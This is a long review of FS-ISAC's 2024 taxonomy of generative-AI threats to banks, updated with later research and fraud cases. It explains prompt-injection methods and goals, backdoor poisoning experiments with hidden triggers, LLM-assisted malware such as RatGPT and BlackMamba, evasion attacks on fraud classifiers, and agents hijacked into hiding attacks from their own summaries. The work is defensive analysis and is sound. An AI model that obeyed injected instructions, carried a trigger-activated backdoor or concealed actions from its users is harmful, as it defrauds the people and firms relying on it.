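# FS-ISAC's Adversarial AI Frameworks: its threat taxonomy, risk ratings and control mappings

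## What the FS-ISAC paper is and how it sorts threats

The Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center (FS-ISAC) is a not-for-profit organization of banks and other financial firms that warn one another about cyberattacks. According to FS-ISAC (2024), it was founded in 1999 and its members have $100 trillion in assets across 75 countries.

FS-ISAC's *Adversarial AI Frameworks* (2024) is a 56-page paper on the threats that generative AI poses to financial firms. Generative AI (GenAI) is AI that produces text, images, audio, video or code. Most of the paper is about large language models (LLMs), the generative models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. LLMs learn from large amounts of text and answer written requests called prompts. The paper contains a taxonomy (a scheme that names and sorts threats), risk ratings, and lists of controls, which are measures that make a threat less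 likely or less harmful.

The paper lists five contributors: Hiranmayi Palanki and John Hancock of American Express, Benjamin Dynkin of Wells Fargo, Monica Maher of Goldman Sachs, and Mike Silverman of FS-ISAC. They worked through FS-ISAC's AI Risk Working Group, with Dynkin as chair and Palanki as vice chair. According to a disclaimer, the views are not necessarily those of the writers or their employers, so the paper is not a guide to how Goldman Sachs or Wells Fargo secures its own systems.

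FS-ISAC released the paper on February 15, 2024, as part of a series of six. *Building AI into Cyber Defense* covers how defenders can use AI, and FS-ISAC's *Combating Threats and Reducing Risks Posed by AI* (2024) covers ways to reduce threats from outside and inside a firm. The other three deal with policy: principles for responsible AI, a workbook for assessing GenAI vendors, and a template for rules on employees' use of outside AI tools. In FS-ISAC's overview of the series, *Financial Services and AI* (2024), the working group called the taxonomy paper "foundational" for the other five because it supplies the common definitions. The taxonomy paper is intended for security staff, software engineers and IT departments.

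### Aims and limits

The working group aimed to survey existing frameworks for AI threats, risks and controls, find gaps in them, influence improvements to those frameworks and to security tools, and standardize a taxonomy of GenAI threats for the financial sector.

Adversarial AI Frameworks focuses mainly on LLMs because they have the widest uses and form the common base of models that also handle images and sound. It gives less attention to "white box" attackers, who know everything about a model and its training data, than to attackers with partial knowledge or none. That is reasonable for a bank that rents its model from a vendor, since most attackers will not have the vendor's files. The paper gives no advice on how much risk a firm should tolerate, or on acceptable residual risk (the risk that remains after controls), because both depend on how each firm uses AI.

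FS-ISAC is less consistent about how complete its taxonomy is. The executive summary describes a framework "designed to comprehensively cover AI threats to financial sector entities," but two pages later, in the statement of scope, FS-ISAC acknowledges that no taxonomy can review every threat in such a fast-moving field. The second, more modest claim is the better standard for judging the paper.

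### Where the threats sit in a bank's application

An architecture diagram early in the paper shows the parts of a typical LLM application, split between the firm's own domain and an outside model provider's. Suppose a bank builds an assistant that answers staff questions about lending policy. When an employee types a question, the application looks up relevant passages in a vector store, a database that holds documents in numerical form so that software can search them by meaning. The application then sends the question and passages to the provider's model through a security gateway meant to block personal data and malicious prompts. The provider's side includes the model, its training and fine-tuning (further training for a narrower job), and a store of past prompts and chat history.

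The diagram labels the model "stateless," meaning that it keeps nothing from one request to the next, so any memory of a conversation has to be stored in a database. This makes the prompt store important for a bank to protect, because a thief who gets into it can read what employees typed without accessing the model.

FS-ISAC attaches a dozen threat labels to this layout. The threats on the input side are bad bots, improper input from a rogue insider, sensitive data that leaks through prompts, and prompt injection, which is input that makes a model depart from its operator's instructions. Retrieval from the vector store can bring in malicious content. The API, the programming interface through which the application sends requests to the model, can be misused. The provider's domain has the most threats: a breach of the hosting company, tampering with training data, biased training, leaks of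 stored data, and membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a particular record was in the training data. Open-source components add software supply chain risks. The model's answers can contain toxicity, bias, ethical problems and hallucinations.

A bank can tighten security on its own gateway and clean its own vector store, but much of what the diagram shows happens in vendors' systems, where the bank cannot inspect training data or patch servers. The vendor workbook in the same series is meant for that part of the problem.

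### The fifteen categories

The taxonomy itself has 15 top-level categories. FS-ISAC calls 12 of them unique to GenAI or novel, and 3 existing cyber threats.

| Group | Category | What it covers | Threat to AI or from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | Hallucinations | False information presented as fact | From the firm's own AI |
| New | Prompt injections | Input that overrides a model's instructions | To AI |
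| New | Toxicity | Hateful or harmful output | From the firm's own AI |
| New | GenAI generated attacks | Phishing, deepfakes, malware and fraud made with GenAI; insiders leaking secrets to outside models | From others' AI, mostly |
| New | Third-party LLM supply chain compromise | A breach of the model provider | To AI |
| New | Multi-modal threats | Malicious prompts aimed at models that also take images or audio | To AI |
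| New | Ethics | Content without attribution to its origins | From the firm's own AI |
| New | Excessive agency | Too many functions, permissions or too much autonomy for a model | From the firm's own AI |
| New | Societal biases | Output skewed by gender, race, religion and so on | From the firm's own AI |
| New | Model theft | Copying or removing a proprietary model | To AI |
| New | Insecure design | Missing security controls in the application | To AI |
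| New | Poisoning attack | Tampering with training data, fine-tuning data or the model | To AI |
| Existing | Data extraction and leakage | Private data taken from a model, dataset or component | To AI |
| Existing | Supply chain vulnerabilities | Flawed datasets, models, plug-ins or other components | To AI |
| Existing | Denial of service | Overloading a model or running up its costs | To AI |

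The last column shows whether a threat is to an AI application or from one. The working group mentions this distinction briefly but does not use it to organize its list. It is arguably more useful than the division into new and existing threats. A bank that has banned every AI tool from its offices faces no threat to its AI, but criminals can still call its staff with a cloned voice. Different teams also usually handle the two kinds of threat, since the people who run a chatbot are rarely the ones who fight payment fraud.

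The category "GenAI generated attacks" falls on both sides of this division. It includes malicious insiders who pass secrets to an outside model, even though the model only receives the secrets and generates nothing harmful. Because the definition requires malice, it excludes a more ordinary problem that FS-ISAC describes in the overview paper, in which employees paste in personal data for legitimate reasons. That problem fits only under data leakage.

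#### Old and new

The paper's division between new and existing threats is inconsistent. FS-ISAC puts societal biases in the unique-or-novel group, but writes in the definition that biases "are not unique to GenAI" and that the large training sets only let in more of them. It makes the same argument about privacy leakage, that it is an old problem at a larger scale, but puts it under existing threats. Poisoning is also in the new group, although the paper reproduces definitions from NIST, the US standards institute, which lists targeted poisoning under "predictive" AI, the older models that classify things or estimate numbers.

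Supply chain compromise appears in both groups. The distinction is defensible, since a break-in at the model provider is a different event from a bug in a plug-in, but the detailed chapters blur it. Unauthorized access to prompt stores appears under third-party compromise, insecure design and data leakage. Denial of service is its own category and also a sub-entry of third-party compromise and of insecure design. A bank that tried to count incidents by category would get different totals depending on who classified them.

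FS-ISAC's listing of model inversion as a type of poisoning is harder to defend. In this attack, someone queries a model repeatedly and infers private details of its training data from the answers, without changing the model. FS-ISAC defines poisoning as intentional tampering that modifies a model's decisions, so model inversion doesn't qualify. Twelve pages later, the paper lists the attack again under data leakage, in nearly the same words, and that entry does fit its definitions.

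The paper's 15 categories leave out evasion attacks, which alter an input so that a trained model misclassifies it, for example a fraudulent transaction disguised to look legitimate to a fraud filter. Evasion does have its own heading in the detailed part of the paper. The working group cites lack of space for leaving out the individual attack types, but the omission of evasion is odd because banks relied on classification models long before they had chatbots.

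#### Threats without an attacker

Despite the word "adversarial" in its title, the paper also covers hallucination, toxicity, bias and ethical problems, which can arise without an attacker. FS-ISAC acknowledges this in the overview by discussing bias, hallucinations and unethical use under a separate heading from attacks.

FS-ISAC treats hallucinations most carefully, sorting them by what the false answer contradicts. It may contradict the facts, as when an assistant invents a regulation; the user's input, as when a summary of a loan agreement includes a clause the agreement lacks; or something the model wrote earlier in the conversation. FS-ISAC labels the last two kinds "closed-domain," meaning tied to a firm's particular use, and puts them in scope for treatment. It labels factual errors "open-domain," which seems to leave them out, but its table of remedies covers them too. They include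 invented names of open-source software packages, for which FS-ISAC prescribes vulnerability scans and updates. The same table lists application logs and customer communications as "attack vectors" for hallucinations, although these are places where a false answer can end up without any attack.

The working group divides toxicity into biased, discriminatory, harmful, illegal and unprofessional content, so bias appears here as well as in its own category. The group judges that regulatory, legal and reputational risk is higher when a model answers customers directly. The taxonomy lists three sources of bias: the model's architecture, its training data, and the optimization process that fits the model to the data. The group files automation bias, the tendency to prefer a machine's result regardless of its error rate, under architecture, although it is a habit of the people reading the output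 and changing the architecture will not cure it.

Ethics is the weakest of the four. The opening list defines it as missing attribution for AI-made content, but the detailed chapter defines it as the safe and responsible use of data sources and outputs. The chapter then explains "use of unethical training data" as the use of unethical data to train a model, which a security team could not test for.

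Including these categories still makes sense for a bank. A chatbot that insults a customer or misstates a fee does damage whether or not anyone provoked it. Attackers sometimes do provoke such output, and the chapter on prompt injection lists toxic content as one of their possible goals. But security analysts usually ask who the attacker is and what the attacker knows, and those questions don't apply to a spontaneous hallucination. The paper would have been clearer if it had put such failures in a separate group.

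### Errors in the definitions and the footnotes

Several definitions are wrong, apparently because of copy-and-paste errors. For example, the detailed entry for excessive agency uses the text for model theft, "unauthorized access, copying, or exfiltration of proprietary models," followed by a sentence on societal bias that belongs in a different chapter. The correct definition is in the opening list, 25 pages earlier.

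Under malicious code, the paper gives "quick code generation" the definition of misinformation and "code obfuscation" (disguising code so that analysts and scanners cannot easily read it) the definition of disinformation. It does not define either threat anywhere else, so readers cannot recover the intended definitions from it. The supply chain chapter also appears to swap the definitions of two entries on open-source software. It describes vulnerable components under "non-commercial use license violations" and non-commercial material in a commercial model under "use of vulnerable open-source components."

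These are editing errors, and a specialist will understand the paper despite them. They matter more here than in an ordinary white paper because standard terms were one of the group's four aims, and five other papers are supposed to build on these terms.

The sourcing has a similar problem. Of the 29 numbered notes, 13 cite *RatGPT* (Beckerich, Plein and Coronado, 2023), and 7 of those cite nothing else. The text also refers to a note 30, on supply chain vulnerabilities, that is missing from the list.

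*RatGPT* describes one experiment, in which Beckerich and colleagues built a program that looks harmless and contains no malicious code when the victim opens it. Once running, it sends prompts to ChatGPT, which writes the malicious part. It assembles the address of the attacker's server from ChatGPT's answers to history questions, such as the year of the neutron's discovery. The program then prompts ChatGPT to use a web-browsing plug-in to look up the attacker's website, which holds commands, and sends stolen data back inside the web addresses it requests. The only traffic visible on the victim's network is to ChatGPT. In the demonstration, the researchers retrieved a password file they had planted. They also reported that ChatGPT often wrote incomplete code and that message limits and anti-bot checks were obstacles.

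The experiment is good support for the two notes on attacks that criminals make with GenAI. It is weak support for the two on third-party compromise, because it abused a provider's service without breaching the provider. It is the wrong source for the nine notes on multi-modal threats, toxicity, poisoning, model theft, excessive agency and ethics, because the study does not cover those subjects, apart from a loose connection between excessive agency and plug-ins that can visit any website. A lightly reworded version by Beckerich and colleagues has the same scope, so a later revision does not explain the citations. These citations don't make the definitions false, but a reader who wants evidence on poisoning, for example, would do better to start with the NIST taxonomy, which the FS-ISAC paper also cites.

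### Circulation since 2024

The paper has reached readers outside FS-ISAC's membership. FST's *Benefits of AI will outweigh risks for FSIs if used right* brought the series to Australian readers, and American Banker's *Treasury issues new AI risk tools for banks* mentioned FS-ISAC's papers on adversarial threats and responsible AI as earlier industry guidance. The clearest sign of continuing readership is that Health-ISAC, the equivalent body for healthcare, placed the paper in its members' document library under its original title. AHA's *H-ISAC TLP White FS-ISAC Artificial Intelligence White Paper Series* (2025), an American Hospital Association notice dated September 9, reports that Health-ISAC shared it "for situational awareness," which does not amount to adopting the taxonomy.

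In its 2024 overview, FS-ISAC promised that the working group would update and expand its papers. FS-ISAC has since expanded the collection with new titles. It announced a separate taxonomy of deepfakes in October 2024 (FS-ISAC, 2024) and released a guide for executives on adopting GenAI in March 2025 (Williams, 2025). *Preparing the Enterprise for AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery* later updated an April 2026 advisory on AI that finds software flaws. As of June 2026, FS-ISAC still listed the 2024 taxonomy among its publications and had listed no revised edition, so the misplaced definitions were still current.

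## Attacks on a financial firm's AI systems

### Prompt injection

FS-ISAC spends more pages on prompt injection than on any other threat. An LLM receives one stream of text that combines the bank's instructions, the user's question, and any documents the application has looked up. Anyone who can write part of that stream can try to redirect the model.

In direct injection, the attacker is the user and types the prompt. The attacker usually wants content that the model should refuse to produce, or private information about its training data, its instructions or other people's prompts. FS-ISAC groups the techniques by how they work. Some create a conflict with the operator's instructions, for instance by giving the model a role to play or telling it not to refuse. Others disguise the request in a cipher or a foreign language that the model can read but its safety training did not cover. FS-ISAC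 reserves the word "jailbreak" for an injection whose effect lasts, so that the attacker can keep making forbidden requests without repeating the injection.

In indirect injection, an attacker without access to the application plants instructions in a website or an outside tool for the model to retrieve. In stored injection, the instructions are in the application's own database. If someone inserted them into the vector store behind the bank's lending-policy assistant, every employee whose question retrieved that passage would get a compromised answer.

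Because the victim of an indirect injection is often the user, the attacker has a wider choice of goals. FS-ISAC adopts four from NIST:

- **Availability:** The assistant stops being useful. Hidden instructions give it a long task before each answer, or forbid it to use its tools.
- **Integrity:** The assistant gives wrong answers, such as a summary of a loan file that omits a default.
- **Privacy:** Data leaves the firm. In one version, the answer contains an invisible one-pixel image, and the request that fetches the image carries the user's chat to the attacker's server.
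- **Abuse:** The assistant works for the attacker, for example by recommending a fraudulent website to customers.

#### Is a prompt like a database query?

As one defense, FS-ISAC recommends treating prompt inputs "similarly to SQL," the language applications use to query databases. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a form field and a vulnerable application runs it. The standard fix is a parameterized query, in which the application sends the command and the user's text separately, so the database never runs the text as a command.

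In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which objects to comparing the two attacks. David C argues that an LLM has no equivalent of the parameterized query, because it only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, and nothing inside it separates commands from data. Filters, special training and markers around outside text make injection harder, but he doubts that they will ever stop it completely. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy," meaning a component that an outsider can manipulate into misusing its privileges. He therefore advises designers to assume that some injections will succeed and to use ordinary code to limit the damage. He also endorses the rule that when a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's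 level. An assistant reading a stranger's email would then have no access to payment tools.

David C is right about the mechanism, but his objection does not invalidate all of FS-ISAC's advice. FS-ISAC recommends parameterized queries for applications that turn an employee's question into a database query. Such queries protect the values that go into them, but they help much less if the model writes the whole query, because an attacker who steers the model gets a well-formed query for the wrong records. A read-only account limited to the records the employee may see would be a better safeguard.

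The advice to clean text before it enters the vector store is weaker, since an attacker can reword an instruction endlessly. FS-ISAC acknowledges elsewhere in the paper that defenses against specific injections are unlikely to work. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering. For example, a plausible request from a supplier contains no suspicious string for a filter to remove.

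Filters can miss cruder attacks too. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on financial AI, describes experiments by Hackett and colleagues in which text hidden inside emoji got past injection detectors every time on two datasets. The model behind the detector could still read the hidden text. A bank that relies on its security gateway to catch malicious prompts has the same weakness.

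#### How often injection succeeds

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent measurement, a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, including finance. An attack counted as a success only if the agent (a model that acts through tools) took a specified harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, also gave no sign of the attack in its final answer. In one scenario, the attacker had to make an email assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. Attackers succeeded 8,648 times, about 3% of attempts. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

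Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on agents' vulnerability to single-turn attacks, because contestants could see the whole conversation beforehand and knew exactly which action to aim for. A real attacker would know less but could try many times. Successes rose roughly in line with attempts throughout the contest. If attempts were independent, 200 of them at a 0.5% success rate would give a 63% chance of at least one success, and sending 200 emails to a bank costs almost nothing.

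Newer models do better on some tests. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks in OpenAI's tests, but indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports the best result so far, in which no attack on Anthropic's Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. This is evidence against the most pessimistic reading of David C's argument. But in a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded against the same model 2% of the time. A bank could probably accept that rate for a tool that drafts memos, but not for one that can send money.

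### Poisoning

In a poisoning attack, an attacker tampers with a model or its training data before anyone uses the model. FS-ISAC names three targets. The first is pre-training data, the huge collection of text from which a vendor builds a model. Tampering with it can affect everything the model produces. The second is fine-tuning data, which is used to adapt the model to a narrower job. Tampering with it affects how the model does that job. The third is the finished model, which an attacker can alter, for example, by hiding malicious code in a component that the bank gets from a supplier.

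The types of poisoning in the paper differ in how much of the model's behavior they change. An availability attack ruins accuracy on all inputs. Subpopulation poisoning affects groups of similar cases, such as loan applicants from one region, and targeted poisoning affects only a few chosen cases. A backdoor lets the model behave normally until an input contains a trigger, a phrase or pattern that the attacker chose in advance. The narrower attacks are arguably worse for a bank, because routine accuracy tests will catch a model that is inaccurate on all inputs but may miss one that approves a single fraudster.

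Even crude tampering with training data can make a model miss far more fraud. In one experiment that Zeng and colleagues describe, researchers flipped 5% of the labels in an insurance-fraud dataset, and the share of frauds that the resulting model caught fell from 88% to 47%.

FS-ISAC rates the inherent risk of poisoning (the risk before controls) as low, or medium if a firm uses fine-tuned models. The only reason it gives for the low rating is that detecting poisoning in a vendor's model "may be computationally infeasible." This is an odd reason, because an attack that is hard to detect isn't necessarily unlikely or harmless.

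#### The 250-document experiment

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested the assumption in earlier research that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which for a large model means an unrealistic amount of text. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns), and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each document contained ordinary text, then a trigger, then gibberish, so that a poisoned model would produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

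The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on every size of model, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. When the team fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests after a trigger, success again depended on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on their share of the data.

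This undermines any low rating based on the difficulty of the attack, because almost anyone can publish 250 web pages. A low rating based on limited harm is easier to defend. Anthropic describes the backdoors as simple and the behaviors as low-stakes, and a thief gains little from making a bank's chatbot print nonsense. Souly and colleagues also found, in a separate test, that further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor. The fine-tuning result should worry a bank more, because a bank's fine-tuning set is far smaller than the web, contractors may supply part of it, and the backdoor in that experiment switched off the model's refusals.

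#### Clean data that strengthens the poison

FS-ISAC's first defenses against poisoning are to limit access to outside data sources and vet them carefully. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) shows how poisoned data can pass that vetting. The researchers told a model to answer only in German, then had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for prompts that mentioned the name Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, trained only on these lists, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 harmless lists written for other users to the training data, the copy answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

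Their explanation is that in the poisoned lists, the trigger (Michael) and the task (continuing a list of numbers) always appear together, so training can attribute the hidden trait to either. It favors the task, which is the more prominent feature, and the trait then doesn't show up in ordinary conversation. Clean lists include the task without the trait, which leaves the name as the better explanation. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple regression model, where L is the fraction of the trait that appears when a prompt contains the trigger:

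L = 1 / (1 + c/P + c/(a + qN))

P is the number of poisoned examples and N the number of clean ones. q ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c represent how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the researchers' illustrative values (a = 50, c = 1,500) and 5,000 poisoned examples, L rises from about 0.03 with no clean data to 0.76 with 100,000 closely matching clean examples. If q is 0, clean data has no effect. In line with this, the German answers disappeared when the team replaced the clean lists with general instruction data.

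The team also found the effect in a small image classifier, which they trained on mislabeled digits that carried a white patch. The classifier misread 9.8% of other digits carrying the patch when its training data had no clean versions of the mislabeled digits, and 60.5% when clean versions were included. Fraud filters are also classifiers, but nobody has yet shown the effect in one.

A bank could therefore inspect a contractor's file, and even run a trial fine-tune on it, without finding anything, then create a backdoor by merging the file with its own clean records. The experiments used small models and poison that the researchers built themselves, so the practical risk is uncertain. Still, testing the model after the merge, as well as the file before it, would be sensible. Clarke and colleagues also suggest removing templates and tags that identify where data came from, since these can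 act as triggers, but they have not tested this.

### Model theft

FS-ISAC describes three ways to steal a model. A thief can copy the parameters directly, take the training data and build a similar model, or send the model many queries and train an imitation on the answers. The last method requires no break-in. The owner loses its investment in the model and the competitive advantage the model provided. The thief can also study the copy in private, which makes other attacks easier to design.

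FS-ISAC rates this threat low because it knew of no public incident or research that demonstrated the theft of an LLM. That reason was soon outdated, because Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered the complete final layer of two of OpenAI's smaller models for less than $20 in queries. One layer is a small part of a model, and the team recovered it only up to symmetries (transformations that leave the model's outputs unchanged). Still, the attack revealed information about parameters that OpenAI had kept secret.

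American AI companies have since accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of distilling their models. Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, which is essentially FS-ISAC's query route. It is a standard technique and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models, so the objection is mainly about permission.

This does not make model theft a leading risk for most banks. The accusation concerns companies that sell models, and a bank that rents a model has no secret parameters to lose. A bank that has trained its own fraud filter faces a greater risk, because a rough imitation of the filter may be enough for an attacker to learn how to get past it.

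### Evasion

In an evasion attack, the attacker controls only the transactions they make or the details they submit, as any customer does. They adjust these until the bank's classifier approves a fraudulent payment or a bad loan, and the bank loses the money.

FS-ISAC gives evasion only about a page, and says it includes the topic because classifiers can be components of multi-modal LLMs. It still lists three suitable defenses: training the classifier on manipulated inputs, adding random noise to its inputs, and proving mathematically that small changes cannot alter a decision. FS-ISAC warns that the first two reduce accuracy and the third works only for restricted operations.

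The survey by Zeng and colleagues fills much of this gap. Its taxonomy has 17 subtypes of attack, arranged by when they strike.

| Stage | Attacks in the survey | Treatment by FS-ISAC |
|---|---|---|
| Training and updating | Data poisoning (3 subtypes), model poisoning (3) | Poisoning category |
| Deployment | Evasion (4) | One page, outside the 15 categories |
| Operation | Prompt injection (4), deepfakes against identity checks (3) | Prompt injection and GenAI generated attacks |

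The simplest gradient-based method in the survey takes one step. If x is an input and J is the model's error on it, the attacker computes

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇J)

The gradient ∇J shows which direction to change each input feature to increase the model's error, and ε sets the size of the change. Many tiny changes in the right directions can add up to a different decision. A fraudster cannot change every feature, because the bank records some of them, such as the age of an account. The more realistic studies therefore limit which features may change. In one, researchers changed only one or two records in a sequence of transactions and fooled the model more than 80% of the time without access to its internal workings.

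FS-ISAC rates evasion medium, partly because "white box" attacks require detailed knowledge of the algorithm. Attackers can often do without that knowledge by building a substitute model, finding inputs that fool it, and trying the same inputs on the bank's model. Zeng and colleagues describe a test on European credit-card data in which inputs designed to fool one type of model transferred to a quite different type with 94% efficacy. That figure probably overstates the danger, because most features in that dataset are mathematical combinations of the original transaction details, which a fraudster cannot set directly. The result still shows that keeping the algorithm secret is a poor defense.

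The survey does not replace FS-ISAC's taxonomy because it has no subtype for model theft or excessive agency and treats privacy only as a constraint on other attacks. A bank that runs both chatbots and fraud filters would need both documents.

### Excessive agency

Excessive agency, which means giving a model more power than its task needs, is more a design fault than an attack. It increases the damage from an error or an injection. FS-ISAC divides the results into exposure of sensitive data, escalation of privilege, and the spread of unchecked output. A coding assistant can expose sensitive data without any attacker by reading a confidential file in the same folder as the one the user is discussing.

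The paper has no control table for this threat, though some relevant advice appears under other headings, such as requiring a user's approval before a model carries out a task. The missing table is a serious gap now that agents can take actions, though it was tolerable in early 2024, when most bank chatbots only answered questions.

FS-ISAC largely closed the gap in its updated 2026 advisory, *Preparing the Enterprise for AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery*. In Action 11, it tells firms to "separate the model from the authority to act." The model may propose actions but holds no credentials. Ordinary code checks permissions, carries out approved actions and logs the results. A person must approve consequential actions, including financial and destructive ones, and the firm limits the agent's steps, running time and cost. This is close to what David C recommends, and it does not depend on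 a filter recognizing every malicious prompt.

Suppose an agent reads a supplier's invoice in which an attacker has hidden instructions to change the account number. If the agent has its own access to the payment system, the money goes to the attacker. Under action 11, the agent can only submit a payment request. The code that checks the request finds that the account does not match the supplier's record and stops the payment or passes it to an employee for approval.

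The employee's approval is the weaker of these two checks. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, an attack usually had to leave no trace in the agent's final answer to succeed, and contestants managed this thousands of times. An employee who sees only the agent's description of a payment could therefore approve a fraudulent one. The approval screen should take the payee and amount directly from the payment request and omit the agent's summary.

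## Attacks that criminals carry out with AI

FS-ISAC's category "GenAI generated attacks" covers crimes in which the attacker, not the bank, runs the model. FS-ISAC describes most of them as standard attacks that generative AI accelerates. Each changes a particular step of an ordinary fraud or break-in.

| Attack | Step that AI changes | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Studying the target | Faster research on a firm's staff and systems |
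| Social engineering | The first approach | Fluent messages, either tailored to one person or sent in bulk |
| Deepfakes | Proof of identity | A false voice, face or document to support a false story |
| Bots | Avoiding detection | Automated accounts that behave more like people |
| Malicious code | Building the tools | Quicker writing, rewriting and disguising of malware |
| Information operations | Persuading the public | Fake articles, videos and accounts that back one another up |
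| Insider leaks | Getting data out | An outside chatbot into which an employee can paste secrets |

Social engineering, or tricking people into handing over money or access, probably gains the most from AI. Criminals once had to choose between writing a few careful messages to people they had researched and sending a crude one to thousands, but an LLM can write thousands of careful ones. FS-ISAC gives much the same reason for rating the threat high. It also lists "deepfake-as-a-service," in which a third party makes the fake for a customer, so even a gang with few resources can use one.

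FS-ISAC's detailed chapter covers the first six types but not the insider. An insider could still find an outside chatbot a convenient way to take data out of a firm where many employees use one, since the traffic would look like ordinary work.

FS-ISAC describes a hypothetical information operation in its companion paper on combating AI threats. A bank suffers a data breach, and a local news broadcast then shows a deepfake of the bank's security chief ranting about its defenses. Fake articles on social media support the story, and customers lose faith in the bank and then in the industry. The real breach makes the fake believable. FS-ISAC's advice includes watching for material about senior leaders, watermarking the bank's genuine videos and rehearsing a response. Watermarks would help least here, because viewers wouldn't expect a leaked rant to carry the bank's official mark.

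### The 2024 baseline

In February 2024, FS-ISAC reported the security community's view that attackers were experimenting with AI, but that most of their operational use was limited and related to social engineering.

The evidence that criminals used AI in attacks was thin. One example was an email campaign that spread the DarkGate malware. AI detectors gave a 71% likelihood that the criminals had used generative AI, but that figure is only a software estimate of where the text came from. Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, made a better argument when he described asking a model for a formal email in which one bank employee urgently tells another to wire money. Bank employees often send legitimate emails like that, so little in the request would cause a model to refuse it.

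FS-ISAC was skeptical of chatbots sold to criminals. The seller of WormGPT advertised it in June 2023 as a model without limits, but later admitted that it had guardrails on subjects including ransomware and financial crime, and stopped selling it in August. FraudGPT and WolfGPT probably just passed requests to ChatGPT and similar services through stolen accounts. Models could help a novice write basic malware, but someone with technical skill still had to check and correct the code.

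### BlackMamba and layered defense

The paper's main example of AI-written malware is BlackMamba, a proof of concept that the security company HYAS Labs demonstrated in March 2023. Like RatGPT, the experimental program by Beckerich and colleagues, BlackMamba arrives with only harmless code and has an LLM write the malicious part, a keylogger that records what the victim types. The keylogger's code is new each time, so a scanner that looks for known malicious code has nothing to match. According to HYAS, at least one leading product for detecting attacks on computers missed it. BlackMamba sends out the stolen keystrokes through a Microsoft Teams webhook, a web address that lets software post messages to a Teams channel.

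FS-ISAC breaks the attack into three things it needs and lists eight controls against them. The most useful controls work as follows:

- **Delivery:** The attacker has to get the program onto a computer, for example by email. A secure email gateway can stop it there.
- **Contact with the model:** The program has to reach an LLM. A web proxy that blocks LLM services, or allows them only for certain staff, leaves it without a keylogger.
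- **Removal of the data:** The program has to send out what it records. If the bank requires authorization for Teams webhooks, the keystrokes stay inside.

These three controls can work without detecting the malicious code, which keeps changing, and any one of them is enough to stop the attack. If each missed one attack in five, and they failed independently, fewer than one attack in a hundred would get past all three.

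However, it is optimistic to assume the layers are independent. A bank that lets all its staff use ChatGPT weakens the second layer everywhere. RatGPT sends stolen data out through ChatGPT, so the Teams control would not affect it and the second and third layers become one. FS-ISAC's list also includes prompt filters and human review of the model's output. These controls work if the malware goes through the bank's own gateway, but malware that carries its own key to an outside model can avoid them.

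### Deepfakes and payment fraud

FS-ISAC rated deepfakes high because AI-enabled fraud was increasing, and later created a separate taxonomy for them. Large losses have since supported the rating.

An early case became public in the same year as the paper. Fortune (2024) reported that an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering and design firm, joined a video call with deepfakes of the chief financial officer and other colleagues. He had been suspicious at first, but the call reassured him, and he sent the fraudsters $25.6 million in 15 transactions.

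Criminals can also do this with a voice alone. In early 2025, callers in Italy allegedly used an AI imitation of the defense minister, Guido Crosetto, to ask wealthy businesspeople for money to ransom journalists in the Middle East. According to ANSA's *Moratti, Menarini, Beretta victims of Crosetto scam* (2025), the oil businessman Massimo Moratti reportedly paid about €1 million, the only one of the three complainants to pay.

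The most relevant case for a bank began in February 2026 at Fideuram, the private banking division of Intesa Sanpaolo, Italy's largest bank. Pro TV's *O bancă italiană, ținta unei fraude de 95 de milioane de euro* (2026) reports that Fideuram's chairman, Paolo Molesini, received a WhatsApp message that appeared to come from Intesa's chief executive and asked for urgent help with a foreign transaction. A caller who seemed to be a senior partner at a large law firm then confirmed the instruction. According to il Giornale's *La voce clonata che ha ingannato Fideuram* (2026), the caller used an AI copy of a well-known business lawyer's voice.

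Molesini told his finance department to arrange a series of transfers abroad, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Messaging Scam Costs Italy's Top Bank Intesa Millions, Sources Say* (2026). The transfers totalled €95 million. The money went to accounts in China and Hong Kong, and the bank recovered about two-thirds of it, according to Arnold's *كيف أصبح الذكاء الاصطناعي أكبر تهديد للقطاع المالي العالمي؟* (2026), an Arabic translation of a Financial Times article. About €36 million was still missing in September. Molesini later resigned, for what il Giornale describes as personal reasons. The account of the fraud comes largely from two unnamed people who spoke to Reuters, so some details may change.

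The criminals used AI for only part of the attack. Anyone can type a WhatsApp message in a chief executive's name, and criminals impersonated executives long before they could clone voices. The cloned voice seemed to provide independent confirmation from a second person, which a careful employee would want before sending the money.

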